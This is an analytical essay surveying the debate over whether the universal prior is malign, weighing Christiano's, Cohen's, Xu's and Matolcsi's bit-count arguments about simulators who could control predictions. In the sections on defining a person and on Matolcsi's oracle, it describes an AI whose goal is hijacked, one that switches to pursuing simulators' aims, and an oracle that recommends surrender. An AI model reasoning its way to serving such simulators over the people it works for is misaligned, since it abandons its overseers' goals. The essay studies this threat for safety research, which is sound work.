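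They correspond to read-out rules of about 1,000 bits for the camera and 600 bits for the high-energy events. If the two hypotheses were equal in every other way, the simulators would be favored by 2^400 to 1. But the simulators also have to write this camera's data, which brings in the targeting cost, and they might guess the wrong channel or never try at all. If these losses come to k bits, the odds in their favor are 2^(400 − k) to 1:

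| Bits lost (k) | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10^120 to 1 for the simulators |
| 100 | 2.0 × 10^90 to 1 for the simulators |
| 390 | 1,024 to 1 for the simulators |
| 400 | even |
| 450 | 1.1 × 10^15 to 1 for the camera |

The simulators can therefore remain overwhelmingly favored after large losses, but a loss of just over 400 bits reverses the result. The result depends just as much on the starting figures. If a rule for reading the camera took only 500 bits and the simulators had nothing better than their 600-bit channel, the camera would be favored by 2^100 to 1, or about 1.3 × 10^30 to 1, before any of these losses.

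The example gives both hypotheses the same laws of physics, so the length of those laws cancels out. If the simulators lived in a simpler universe, the advantage of the program containing them could be far larger. Their laws might take 284 bits, as in the story, while Hutter's rough estimates for ours start at 16,000. But the simulators would then have to choose our universe from all the others they might study, and the extra bits needed to specify that choice would count against the advantage of shorter laws.

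### From a camera to a person

The intended read-out rule is harder to write for a person than for a camera. A program that predicts a camera can read either the camera itself or the memory that stores its images, but a program that defines a person can't take the shortcut of reading the recording device. The simulators avoid this difficulty when they write the record, because they can simulate our universe, find the experiment and copy the data that the experimenters collected. The program that contains the simulators then has one universe inside another, but its text has to specify only the outer universe and the rule for reading it.

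If the data are pairs of stimuli and responses, the program must also accept new stimuli, so a physics-level hypothesis needs more bits to specify locations. Simulators could set aside a second easily described cell to receive the input. When a stimulus arrived, they could present it to their simulated person and write the response in the output cell. Making the read-out rule wait for the response would add little to the program's length. But the simulators would have to choose a suitable input channel as well as an output channel.

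The same weakness would affect other proposals that define a person from examples. *Safe AI from question-answering* describes an AI that chooses whichever of two actions its user would think better after considering the situation at great length. The paper defines "the user" as the mapping from inputs to outputs that a given method would learn from some concrete examples. Nobody could use this definition to find the mapping efficiently, so the AI consults a system that estimates the probability of mathematical statements. If the learning method favored the shortest program, and that program contained simulators, a more accurate system would be better at predicting the simulators' answer.

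The biggest difference from the camera case is that nobody can check the answer to the hypothetical question. When simulators misreport a camera's next image, the real image soon arrives and their program loses weight. They can influence only a few decisions before that weight is gone, so they have to save their false predictions for occasions that matter. In Christiano's definition of a person, the record is complete before anyone asks the virtual human what is valuable, and no real person ever goes through the imagined centuries of reflection. Simulators could therefore reproduce the entire record and then write any value function they liked without their program losing weight, and that value function would determine everything the AI tried to do.

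The simulators could also influence the answer less directly. In 2011, Christiano considered the possibility that a simulator with far greater resources might change a simulated person's surroundings without the person noticing. The person would then answer sincerely, but based on what the simulators had shown him. No amount of care about outside influence would protect him against simulators who ignored his answer and wrote their own.

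Some simulators might report exactly what the person would have said. The AI would then receive the intended goal, but only because the simulators chose to provide it. If several groups of simulators matched the record and gave different answers, the programs with the most weight would determine the result.

The simulators' answer would be the AI's goal under the definition that Christiano proposed in 2012, so none of this would require the AI to make a mistake. An AI that found the simulator argument convincing would try to work out what the simulators wanted, even if it knew what the real person would have said. An AI that had never considered the argument might pursue the intended goal for years, then change course once it did.

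## Could simulators know where to write the data, and would they bother?

Simulators can reproduce a person's data only by writing it where a read-out rule will look. In 2021 Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, argued that they have no useful way to find that place, because nothing inside a simulated world shows what the program outputs. Christiano replied with his story about the 22-state civilization. The two then argued at length about what simulators could know and why they would devote any resources to writing the data.

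### The tape that no inhabitant can read

Cohen pictures each program as a Turing machine with several tapes. The simulated world occupies the work tapes, which the machine reads and writes. An input tape supplies random bits, and an output tape receives the string. The machine can write to the output tape but never read it, so nothing on that tape affects the world. Two machines could therefore run the same world and produce different strings, and the inhabitants could not find out by experiment which machine they live in.

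In Cohen's version of the prior, all machines with the same number of states have equal weight. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an otherwise identical machine writes a 0. If the inhabitants want the next bit to be a 1, any action that produces a 1 on one machine produces a 0 on the other, so Cohen concludes that no action is better than any other.

He also argues that even a very intelligent civilization can't guess the read-out rule correctly more often than the prior allows, because the inhabitants may know how likely each rule is but can never learn which one applies. His example is a machine with ten states, two work tapes, an input tape and two symbols. It can be in 80 situations (10 × 2 × 2 × 2), and in each it may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That makes 3^80 possible read-out rules, or about 1.5 × 10^38. If all of them are equally likely, the simulators'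 chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 2^127, which is equivalent to 127 bits. Even if they discovered that state 7 organizes most of their physics, they still wouldn't know whether the machine writes anything in that state.

Cohen also doubted that an easily described place is a good place to write. If a machine still has a lot of weight after fitting the data, it must be one of the simplest machines that fit. Much simpler machines could reproduce what happens in a simple part of its world. Inhabitants who think their output matters should therefore expect it to depend on the most complicated features of their world, and controlling those would disrupt things that everyone else values. This argument seems weaker than the one about symmetry, because a single cell is a simple place, but once simulators write to it, its contents are as complicated as what they write.

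### Christiano's replies

Christiano agrees that the inhabitants can't know the read-out rule. He thinks this hardly matters, because the physics-level hypothesis also needs one particular rule out of a vast number, and the people who built the camera knew nothing about the output tape either. The symmetry between 0 and 1 doesn't change the ratio between the two hypotheses' weights. Every rule that reads the camera has a twin that reports the opposite of each bit and so doesn't fit the data, which means each hypothesis loses half its weight, or one bit.

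Christiano also denies that a wrong guess about the read-out rule would make the wrong answer more likely. Suppose the data so far are 010011 and the simulators want the next bit to be a 1. They send 0100111 as a series of high-energy photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. If the read-out rule decodes the frequencies the other way round, the output is 1011000, which disagrees with the data from the first bit, so the program has no effect on the prediction. To make a 0 more likely, the output would have to be 0100110, and no consistent misreading of the message gives that string. He accepts that the simulators couldn't raise the overall share of strings that begin with a 1. They don't need to, because only the machines that decode their message correctly match the existing data.

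The limit on guessing applies to a single guess, but simulators can write to many channels at once. If they write the same data to 1,000 equally likely channels, they save about ten bits. They can also ignore most read-out rules, which produce nonsense or depend on events nobody can control.

Christiano points out that none of the 3^80 rules in Cohen's example could output a camera's data. A rule that writes a 0 whenever the machine enters a certain state records the machine's inner workings, and a camera is an object in the world that those workings produce. The machine needs many additional states to find the camera and decode its data, and it also needs additional states to read most of the channels that simulators might choose. These additions differ in length, so they differ in weight, and simulators who understand their own physics can work out which are short. Cohen's limit would defeat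 the simulators only if the rule for the camera had more weight than the rules for the best channels they could control.

### What Cohen conceded and what he kept

Cohen accepted that some read-out rules add fewer states than others. He also withdrew the claim that the inhabitants are completely ignorant. They can expect the output to have a fairly short description once their world is given, so writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in that world makes it slightly more likely that the output contains the string. He still thought their control would be very limited and imprecise.

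Cohen still had a broader objection to the number of steps in Christiano's story. The simulators guess a channel, act as if the guess were right, and devote resources to something that most of them hardly care about. Christiano treats each of these as a choice that some civilizations would make and counts a few bits for it. Cohen thinks that reasonable agents wouldn't behave this way, so the program would have to make them take each step. With enough steps, a program that picked out important strings directly, without any inhabitants, might be shorter. He later estimated the bits for each step and argued that the bits needed to find the camera are the same on both sides and cancel.

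The simulators could therefore still do their task with a write-only tape, but guessing the channel adds bits that count against them in the comparison with the camera or the person.

### Channels that start too early or run too fast

Another critic of Christiano's argument thought that in most simple universes the easiest channel to describe would be one that no inhabitant could control. In the Game of Life it might be the first live cell, read from step zero, long before anything could evolve. In our universe the easiest place to describe is probably too far away for a signal from Earth ever to reach it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* raises the same objection and gives Christiano's answer that the physics-level hypothesis can't use these channels either.

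The critic replied that the argument needs the simulators to be better off than the physics-level hypothesis, and that an awkward channel seems equally bad for both. Christiano named three advantages for the simulators. They can choose the least awkward channel they control, concentrate on versions of the universal prior that favor their own universe, and aim at important decisions without making the program define importance.

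*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, written in 2025 by a former skeptic, credits the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski with noticing that a very late moment may take many bits to specify, so life would have to evolve fairly early. A round number such as step 10^1,000 would keep the description short, but the simulators would then need to know when that step arrives. In the Game of Life, several patterns can lead to the same next pattern, so inhabitants can't always work backward to the start. Information carried by a pattern that flies away at top speed can also be lost to them for good, so they may never learn the age of their universe.

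They could respond by repeating their message without a break. If the message is a billion bits long, a rule that starts reading at an unknown moment has about one chance in a billion of starting at the beginning of the message, so the uncertainty adds about 30 bits. They wouldn't need a clock if the rule waited for a special pattern.

A channel can also be too fast for simulators to control. The critic suspected that no machine inside the Game of Life could make one cell follow an arbitrary sequence at every step. He compared this to building a working copy of Minecraft inside Minecraft, where the inner game always runs more slowly than the outer one. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* answers part of the objection by noting that simulators can compute the data slowly, store it, and send it quickly afterward. If their physics makes even that impossible, they have to use a slower channel.

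If the person has to answer new questions, stored data would not be enough, and the simulators would need a channel that waits for the person's reply.

### What the simulations would cost

The universal prior ignores running time, but simulators have to use their own resources to run simulations. The same critic thought they might prefer to use the computing power for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

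Christiano expects the total effort to be modest for a large civilization, which can do the research once and send the results through many channels. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds that the effort required is roughly fixed, while the number of universes to influence may be very large, and that civilizations with a lot of computing power might find simpler universes easy to study.

He thinks the hardest case is data that depend on the exact course of history. A high-resolution recording of one person is an example. The words a person uses depend on their language, their upbringing, and thousands of accidents that a rough simulation of Earth would get wrong. A program that gets even one bit in a billion wrong is excluded from the comparison. Simulators who wanted to control the definition of a person would therefore need to simulate history exactly enough to reproduce the whole recording,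 or obtain it some other way.

Christiano admits that exact simulation might take so much computation that the universal prior is harmless on real data. He doubts it, because simulators in a few enormous universes could take an interest in small universes like ours and have enough computing power to simulate them exactly. He also points out that an AI that merely reasons about the prior may be no safer. It can't tell an exact simulation from a slightly inaccurate one any better than the simulators can, so it might expect them to succeed when they would fail.

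### Can anyone simulate a user of the universal prior?

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more basic difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior, so simulators who live inside a program can at best simulate someone who uses an approximation of it. A practical approximation would favor programs that run quickly, so it would give very little weight to one that simulates an entire universe before it outputs anything. The simulators could then influence the true prior, but the only users they could study would be users of approximations, whom they couldn't influence.

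This is worse if the simulators simulate a world where somebody runs many programs, because one of those programs may be the simulators' own. In that case, their simulation contains a copy of itself, which contains another, and each copy runs more slowly than the one outside it. By the time the simulation reached the moment when someone read the channel, the corresponding moment in the simulators' own history would be long past.

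One commenter answered that people often predict a process without running it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will weigh the advice without building a second government with ten more experts. The commenter also pointed to reflective oracles, a mathematical device from work that Christiano contributed to. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it avoids contradiction by answering randomly where a definite answer would make itself false. Another commenter objected that the simulators might get only random answers. If they act on the oracle's prediction of their own message, many messages may be consistent with the prediction, or the only consistent message may be noise.

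Christiano's definition of a person avoids much of this difficulty. To find a target, the simulators need to find the experiment that recorded a person and the text that defines an AI's goal by that record. Both are ordinary physical facts in our universe, so the simulators don't need to compute the universal prior to find them. To judge whether they are likely to succeed, they can compare description lengths by rough argument, as people on Earth already do. They could still be wrong, since nobody can calculate the lengths exactly.

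### Acting in one world out of a hundred

Christiano argues that even if the project takes many resources, the simulators can reduce their average use by leaving the attempt to chance. If they attempt it with a probability of 1% and otherwise use their resources for other things, the project takes 99% less on average. The random bits on the machine's input tape decide whether they act, so data written by simulators keep 1% of the weight they would have had. That is a loss of 6.6 bits, which Christiano rounds to 7.

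Cohen thought this saved nothing. Someone who finds $100 too much for a pair of shoes could buy them with a probability of 1% and pay only $1 on average, but would also get only a hundredth of the benefit on average. In general, tossing a coin to choose between two plans gives the average of their values, which can't be higher than both.

Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to prior weight. The worlds where the simulators did nothing produced no matching data, so they drop out and don't count against the rest. What matters is how the remaining weight compares with that of the physics-level hypothesis. If the simulators would be R times as probable as their rival when they always act, and they act with probability q, their share of the posterior is

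share = qR / (qR + 1)

Christiano's example has R = 1,000. The table adds smaller values of q and a case where the simulators start out 1,000 times less probable than their rival.

| Probability of acting | Share if R = 1,000 | Share if R = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 90.9% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.0001% |

If simulators with a large lead halve their effort, their share of control falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose complete control is worth 10 units and full effort uses resources worth 5. If they always act, they gain 9.99 units and use 5, for a net gain of 4.99. If they act 1% of the time, they gain 9.09 and use 0.05 on average, for a net gain of 9.04. When they are far behind, their share falls in proportion to their effort, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes is correct.

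The argument for randomizing therefore assumes that the simulators already have a large lead, so it can't be used to show that they do. With the 400-bit lead in Christiano's invented example, losing 7 bits makes no practical difference. The same loss could be decisive if the lead is only a few bits, or if another group of simulators is nearly as probable. Christiano mentions both exceptions and notes that the method works only if the people using the prior take the simulators' policy into account, since otherwise the simulators can't influence their beliefs.

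Uncertainty about the simulators' motives also adds bits to their total. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists strong concern for other universes among the argument's requirements, and suggests that such concern might rest on a philosophical mistake. But if one civilization in a million made that mistake, this requirement would add only about 20 bits. The post concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, though the prior probably causes no trouble in practice.

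### Rivals with other goals

Many groups of simulators might try to influence the same decision in different directions. Their efforts could cancel out, and if they foresaw this, they might not try. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* answers that the group in the simplest universe may have far more influence than the rest, and that groups with different values would care about different decisions, so few of them might compete for any one.

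Even 100 equally influential groups could make the effort worthwhile by each acting with a probability of 1%. If each group chooses randomly and independently for each decision, there is about a 37% chance that exactly one group acts and about a 37% chance that none does. Groups might also reach agreements by predicting one another's reasoning, without communicating between universes. Christiano thinks they would probably bargain in this way and avoid a wasteful contest. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is less confident, because the inhabitants of computable universes may have trouble reasoning about one another.

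Christiano also replies that if few groups try to influence the prior, each of them can gain a lot of influence, which gives others a reason to join. Groups would stop joining only when competition had made the gains small, and by then simulators would already hold most of the weight. This argument works only if the early groups can gain influence with few enough resources, and if the physics-level hypothesis doesn't start with too large a lead.

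Cancellation would help a forecaster more than someone defining a person. If half of the simulators push a forecast up and half push it down, the average may end up near the truth. But if ten groups each replace the person's answer with their own value function, the average is a mixture of ten sets of goals, and nothing makes it resemble what the person would have chosen.

Simulators might also all choose not to manipulate the prior. The discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* supposes that they too use the universal prior to work out which universe they are in, so they would be harmed if others manipulated it. If they all reason alike, each can expect the others to make the same choice, so they all do better by leaving the prior alone. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers a related outcome, in which every civilization distrusts the prior, nobody uses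 it for decisions, and simulators have nothing to gain. In either case, simulators would have a reason to manipulate the prior if some civilization relied on it without thinking about manipulation and couldn't manipulate it in return. An AI whose goal is fixed by Christiano's definition would be an attractive target, since it can't stop relying on the prior without giving up its goal.

### Influencing someone who only reasons about you

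Christiano's own main doubt is whether the simulators have a reason to act. Somebody in our universe can reason about the universal prior and try to work out what simulators would write without anyone running the simulators' program. The simulators can't cause anything here, so it isn't clear why they should use any resources to affect what happens here.

Under causal decision theory, a person should choose an action based on what it would cause. Simulators who follow this theory have no reason to write the data if they are sure that nobody is running them. Under other theories, they have a reason to write it even though no signal passes between the universes, because an accurate reasoner's conclusion about whether they write it will match their decision.

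If one civilization in a million accepts such a theory and acts on it, the simulator hypothesis loses 20 bits. If none does, no simulators write the data and the argument fails. Christiano expects this to be many people's main disagreement with him.

The person or AI doing the reasoning might also refuse to be influenced. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one reader suggested that an agent could decide never to do what simulators want, which would remove their reason to interfere. Another replied that an agent has to choose using some model of the world. If simulators already dominate that model, their predictions look like facts to the agent.

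Christiano describes one case in which causal decision theory would also recommend acting. Suppose the reasoner can simulate the early history of some civilizations and check whether they commit to writing the data. A civilization facing that choice can't tell whether it is in the original program or in the reasoner's simulation. If it is in the simulation, its commitment causes the reasoner to expect the data and so influences a real decision. Christiano considers this perhaps the most robust form of the argument. The reasoner must be able to simulate a civilization at least up to the moment of commitment, which takes much less computation than running the whole program but far more than comparing description lengths.

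## Must the simulators pay for finding the person as well?

Simulators can write any string they like, and almost any string they might write would be useless for controlling one particular person. If they tossed coins to fill a million-bit message, they would match a million-bit record with probability 2^(−1,000,000), and a program that quoted the record outright would do about as well. They have to aim at this person. The targeting cost is the number of bits their program loses because they might have written something else:

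targeting cost = −log₂(probability that the simulators write this person's data)

A physics-level hypothesis needs hundreds of bits to specify one person. Critics of the simulator argument say that simulators also have to choose one person and may need just as many bits to do so. A convenient output channel would then give them no advantage.

### Simulators in our own universe

The objection looks most convincing when the simulators live in the distant future of our own universe. A program that reads a person from the real Earth must simulate physics, pick out the right history and find the person. A program that reads the same person from a simulation must simulate the same physics, pick out a history that contains an advanced civilization, find the simulation and find the person inside it. The second program looks like the first with a step added, so it should be longer.

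But the second program doesn't need the address of the real Earth. It needs the address of a computer, which could be equally short. If the simulators copy the person's data to an easily described place, the program doesn't have to find anyone inside the simulation either. The laws of physics are the same on both sides, so the simulator hypothesis is shorter whenever

simulators' read-out rule + targeting cost + bits lost because they might not try < location cost

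Critics also point out that simulators have many possible histories to choose from. If they could simulate 2^N equally likely Earths and only one contains this person, choosing it takes N bits. However, the physics-level hypothesis also has to produce the right history, so chance events add bits to its total too. If chance events in the simulation have the same odds as in nature, they add the same number of bits to both totals.

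The simulators would lose more bits if their odds differed from nature's. For example, suppose all the gas in a container started in one corner and later spread out. If the laws are deterministic, each starting arrangement leads to exactly one present arrangement, so only a tiny share of the arrangements that look like spread-out gas could have come about this way. Someone who invents a plausible arrangement is choosing from vastly more possibilities. Simulators who invented a plausible present-day Earth would have the same problem. To avoid it, they would have to start from the early universe.

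A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggests that a civilization in our own future might not need to simulate history, because it could reuse the records of whatever people fed into the universal prior. The person and the simulators would then share one history, so most of the bits that specify it would cancel. The remaining difference would come from later events that decide whether the civilization survives, keeps the records and tries to use them.

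### The anthropic update

Simulators have no reason to write out the temperature inside an arbitrary star. In this debate, the anthropic update means considering only strings that affect important decisions made with the universal prior. Simulators can ignore lifeless universes, universes where nobody uses the prior, and decisions that hardly matter. They can also ignore people whose version of the prior gives the simulators' own universe very little weight, because they couldn't influence those people.

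*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives rough figures for the last two steps. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version of the prior. Simulators who ignore the rest can give each remaining universe a million to a billion times as much of their probability, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Xu conservatively assumes that only one decision in 1,000 is important, so ignoring the others saves another 10 bits.

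Suppose the simulators know of 10^18 decisions that someone makes with the universal prior. Picking one at random takes 60 bits. After Xu's two steps, between a million and a billion decisions remain, and picking one takes 20 to 30 bits.

Most of the saving comes before these steps, when the simulators narrow their search from every place in a universe to the few where someone is using the prior. A person's 337-bit address is long because a coordinate system has to cover empty space as well as cities, whereas a list of important decisions leaves out the empty space.

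### A million targets take 20 bits

In the discussion of Cohen's 2021 post, *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano gives a short formula for the targeting cost:

targeting cost ≈ log₂(number of predictions the simulators want to influence)

Specifying one target takes 20 bits if there are a million equally important ones, 40 bits if there are a trillion, and 100 bits if there are 10^30. The simulators would need about 2.8 × 10^101 targets before specifying one took as many bits as the coarse address of one person. Christiano's example, which uses invented numbers, gives the simulators' channel a 400-bit advantage over the camera. A million targets would reduce that advantage to 380 bits.

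Some targets may be more important than others. If simulators write each person's data with a probability proportional to that person's importance, then targeting someone who accounts for a tenth of the total importance takes only 3.3 bits, however many other targets there are.

The number can be this small because the simulators understand what they see. They can watch a simulated Earth, notice that some people are about to rely on the universal prior, and copy the data those people use. Christiano considers the difficulty of doing this mostly unrelated to the difficulty of making a Turing machine read one part of one hard drive.

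Cohen points out that simulators can't improve their overall position by shortening the list. Suppose 128 million decisions matter equally and each group of simulators picks a million of them. Targeting a decision on the list then takes 20 bits instead of 27. But a given decision has only a 1 in 128 chance of being on a particular group's list, so the groups that include it have 1/128 of the weight, which adds back the 7 bits. A group could also concentrate on universes like its own. Then only simulators in a universe like ours would be likely to choose us, and specifying such simulators takes as many bits as the narrower search saves.

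### A small difference between large numbers

Cohen calculates the targeting cost in another way. He takes all the bits needed to specify the data and subtracts the bits saved by the anthropic update. The saving depends on how much of the universal prior's weight belongs to important strings:

bits saved = −log₂(probability that a string drawn from the universal prior is important)

Suppose a million strings are important, and each takes 20,400 bits to specify, including the laws of physics and the location. Each has a weight of 2^(−20,400), so their total weight is about 2^(−20,380). The anthropic update therefore saves 20,380 bits and leaves 20 of the 20,400, which agrees with Christiano's formula. Christiano thinks it is awkward to treat such a small number as the difference between two very large ones.

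Cohen's version is useful, though, when some targets are much easier to specify than others. Suppose people in much simpler universes also make important decisions, so that all important strings together have a weight of 2^(−1,000). If simulators choose targets in proportion to their prior weights, they will nearly always choose somebody in one of those simpler universes. The update then saves only 1,000 bits, and targeting a person in our universe still takes 19,400 bits.

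Even this would not necessarily make the physics-level hypothesis shorter, since it needs 20,400 bits. If everything else about the simulators takes A bits, their program needs A + 19,400, so it is shorter whenever A is less than 1,000. In general,

simulators' lead = bits saved by the anthropic update − A

The simulators therefore win if targeting us takes few bits and A is also small, but they can win even if targeting takes more. They need the anthropic update to save more bits than it takes to produce simulators who make the update and control an output channel. They could also care about complicated universes more than the prior weights suggest, which would reduce the number of bits needed to target us.

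### What Cohen's cancellation achieves

The anthropic update doesn't have to come from simulators. Cohen imagines a program that goes through possible universes, keeps the strings on which important decisions depend, and outputs one of them with a probability proportional to its prior weight. He compares the totals:

- With simulators: bits for simulators to arise, control the output and make the update + bits to specify the camera − bits saved by the update
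- Without simulators: bits to program the update directly + bits to specify the camera − bits saved by the update

The last two terms are the same in both lines, so Cohen cancels them. The comparison then depends only on whether getting the update from simulators takes fewer bits than programming it directly.

Cohen's cancellation introduces a stronger rival to the simulators, a hypothesis that uses their shortcut to find the camera but contains no simulators. After finding the camera, it keeps reading it, and nobody inside the program has a reason to change the data when an important decision arrives. The cancellation does not help a physics-level hypothesis that finds the camera by coordinates. That hypothesis needs as long an address as before, and the simulators could still have a large lead over it.

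The number of targets no longer matters. If the direct search is ten bits shorter than the program that produces the simulators, it is favored by 1,024 to 1, whether there are a million targets or a trillion. Christiano agrees on this point. He says that the simulators control all of the important predictions if their rule has more weight than a rule for finding those predictions, and might influence a small share of them if it has less.

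Christiano had already argued in his 2016 post that any competitor would also have to make the anthropic update, and would have trouble doing so. A program that searches for people who use the universal prior needs a definition of the prior. Defining it takes something like an interpreter for the programming language, written in the language itself, and Christiano thinks even simple interpreters are much longer than the simplest universes that can produce life.

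Cohen thinks the simulators have the same difficulty. An advanced civilization can live only in a universe that can run very complicated computations, so he expects universes that organize themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as universes that organize themselves into life. He admits that intuitions about this can reasonably differ.

### Searching for decisions or for beacons

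Christiano replies that if one program may search through many possible worlds, the simulators' program may do so too, instead of describing one universe and then one channel. It could search every universe for some pattern that simulators can make, such as the sequence that appears most often or the record of the highest-energy experiments. Simulators who guessed the rule could then build a beacon, an object designed for the rule to find.

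The comparison is now between two search rules. The first looks for a decision that somebody would want to influence and reads the data behind it. The second looks for whatever pattern is easiest to describe among those that simulators can control. Christiano finds it extremely likely that the second is shorter. A pattern such as "highest energy" uses a quantity that a simulation of physics already contains, while "a decision that would be valuable to influence" needs definitions of a decision, of value and of the data that someone is using. He can hardly think of a version of the first rule without an obviously simpler counterpart that simulators could exploit.

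Cohen accepts that a search for beacons would take far fewer bits than describing every step of the simulators' story. But he thinks the search would have its own complications. It should look for patterns that somebody seems to have made, rather than patterns that somebody could have made. If it finds several beacons, the program must combine them or decide which takes precedence. It also needs a method for turning a physical object into bits.

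He adds that a narrower category can be easier to define. Every prime number has fewer than six factors, but "prime" is probably simpler to specify than "has fewer than six factors". Important data could likewise be easier to specify than attempted messages, even if the important data are rarer. Cohen's preliminary guess was that the two search rules are within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

Some of his complications apply only to a rule that recognizes simulators. A rule that reads the highest-energy event doesn't have to recognize anyone, and a definite maximum settles which beacon takes precedence. The rule still has to decode the event, as the direct search has to decode a camera or a hard drive. Since nobody has written out either rule, the comparison depends on which ideas seem easy to express in terms of physics.

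*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggests why the difference might be small. If a program could define intelligence briefly, it could use the definition to find decision makers in our universe directly, without simulating another civilization. If it has no brief definition, it could simulate the simple universe in which the simulators evolve, and use the intelligent life that eventually fills that universe as an example of what to look for in ours. The direct search would then need at most the laws of the simulators' universe plus a rule for recognizing similar things elsewhere. But that rule could be long, because the inhabitants of a universe like the Game of Life might have nothing in common with humans at the level of physics.

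### A person who defines an AI's goal

A human whose recorded data define an AI's goal, as in Christiano's 2012 proposal, should be among the simulators' highest priorities. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also predicts that simulators will care about this kind of use, because the decision is important.

Suppose the universes that interest the simulators contain a trillion planets, each with one person whose data an AI's goal depends on. If the simulators treat all these people equally, singling one out takes 40 bits. Picking an arbitrary person on a planet of 8 billion would take another 33 bits, and the simulators would have no motive to do it. A person's data are therefore easier for simulators to target if an AI's goal depends on them than if the same recording goes unused.

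The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy illustrates the effect with a story in her review of Xu's post. Wizards summon an extremely intelligent being to save their world. The being sees that a simulation would explain why it finds itself to be the one they summoned, instead of a milkmaid or some water in the sea, because simulators would concentrate on whoever makes the important decisions. A simulation wouldn't explain the world's laws any better than ordinary physics does.

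*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that the universal prior has no built-in assumption that data come from a brain or a robot. A string of bits could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. A physics-level hypothesis must use some of its bits to rule these places out, while simulators who care only about decision makers never consider them.

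Importance also makes the person easier for an honest program to find. If an AI with this goal reshapes a large part of its surroundings, a program could trace that change back to the person.

A direct search would need more instructions for the person than for a camera, because the important decision depends on the stored record but the program has to read the person instead of the computer that holds the record. The extra instructions would trace the record back to the human who produced it and decode their responses. Simulators can do this work inside their universe, so the two lines in Cohen's comparison would no longer cancel completely.

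### Adding weight by making copies

Simulators may not need a simpler universe or an especially convenient channel if they can run enough simulations. David Matolcsi argues this in a 2024 post, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. He imagines that humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether to fight a neighboring alien civilization or accept its demands. The oracle always tries to predict what people will later observe. It reasons that simulators could run millions of simulations that take little compute, each with an oracle facing the same kind of decision, for every real one, so it is probably in a simulation. If it expects the simulators to reward giving in, it will predict that giving in leads to approval, even when humanity would have won the war.

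In Matolcsi's version, the simulators outweigh the real world by running many simulations, whereas in Christiano's they might run only one, in a place with a very short description. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same. Doubts about whether life can evolve in a tiny Turing machine matter less under Matolcsi's version, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and make up for its longer description by running many simulations.

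The effect on the bit count is easy to calculate. Suppose N copies of a person's data exist, and a separate program of b bits reads each one. Their total weight is

N × 2^(−b) = 2^(−(b − log₂N))

Together, N copies are equivalent to one program that is log₂N bits shorter, so a trillion copies save about 40 bits. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes an argument by Wei Dai that also uses a trillion simulations. Dai supposes that the real planet and the simulators' universe have the same laws of physics and starting conditions of similar length. A pointer to one simulation is then about as long as a pointer to the real planet, so a trillion simulations together have far more weight. Some civilizations may never run such simulations, but Dai expects the large number run by others to compensate.

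Simulators who make copies still have to choose whom to copy. If they divide a trillion simulations equally among a million people, each person gets a million copies. The 40 bits gained from copying then shrink to 20, because it takes 20 bits to single out one of the million people.

The formula also holds only if every copy is as easy to read as the original. Simulations happen later in history than the events they imitate, and if the coordinates must cover 1,000 times as much time, each address becomes ten bits longer. If one short rule lists all the copies, the bits needed to pick one from the list cancel the gain, as they did for the presumptuous philosopher. In a 2025 discussion below *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one commenter denies that a civilization with a trillion simulations of someone gets a trillion times the weight of a civilization with one.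 This is correct if the first simulation is already in the easiest place to describe. If reading that place takes 600 bits and reading any other copy takes 1,000, a trillion additional copies are equivalent to a 960-bit program and add almost nothing.

The places that are easiest to point to may also be hard for simulators to take over. Matolcsi, who dislikes giving moments more weight for being easier to describe, mentions a friend who believes in such weights. The friend said that humanity must have benefited from making the hottest object in the known universe, since people close to it became easier to point to. A commenter replied that natural events still hold the record. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, works at energies of around 10^13 electronvolts, while the Auger observatory in Argentina studies natural particles with energies starting at 10^18.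 Simulators who wanted to use the highest-energy events as their channel would have to reach at least 100,000 times the collider's energy.

Copying could also help the intended explanation. Another commenter on Matolcsi's post argues that if people in the real universe ran enough copies of the system that uses the universal prior, finding one of its users would take almost no bits beyond those that specify the universe. This might protect a forecast whose data reach every copy of the system. It would help less with defining a person, because a thousand copies of the recording would still come from one human brain.

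## What do the published bit estimates add up to?

Mark Xu and Michael Cohen have each estimated the length of a simulator hypothesis by adding up its parts. Both totals are near 100 bits, but Xu concludes that the simulators are likely to have a lot of influence and Cohen concludes that they aren't. They disagree because Xu compares the hypothesis with a megabyte of data, while Cohen compares it with a 30-bit program that searches for important decisions directly.

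### Xu's count in bytes

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* takes the Game of Life as its example of a universe with simulators:

| Part | Bytes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of the Game of Life | 4 | 32 |
| Starting pattern | 8 | 64 |
| Sampling (which cell to read, and how often) | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 14 | 112 |

Xu rounds the total to 16 bytes (128 bits) and thinks 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits) is a reasonable range.

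The figure for the rule is based on real programs. Code golfers, who compete to write the shortest program for a task, have written versions of the Game of Life that take 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes. Xu starts with the 6-byte version but lowers the figure to 4 bytes, because a friend who wrote the 96-byte version thinks the 6-byte one contains only about 4 bytes of information.

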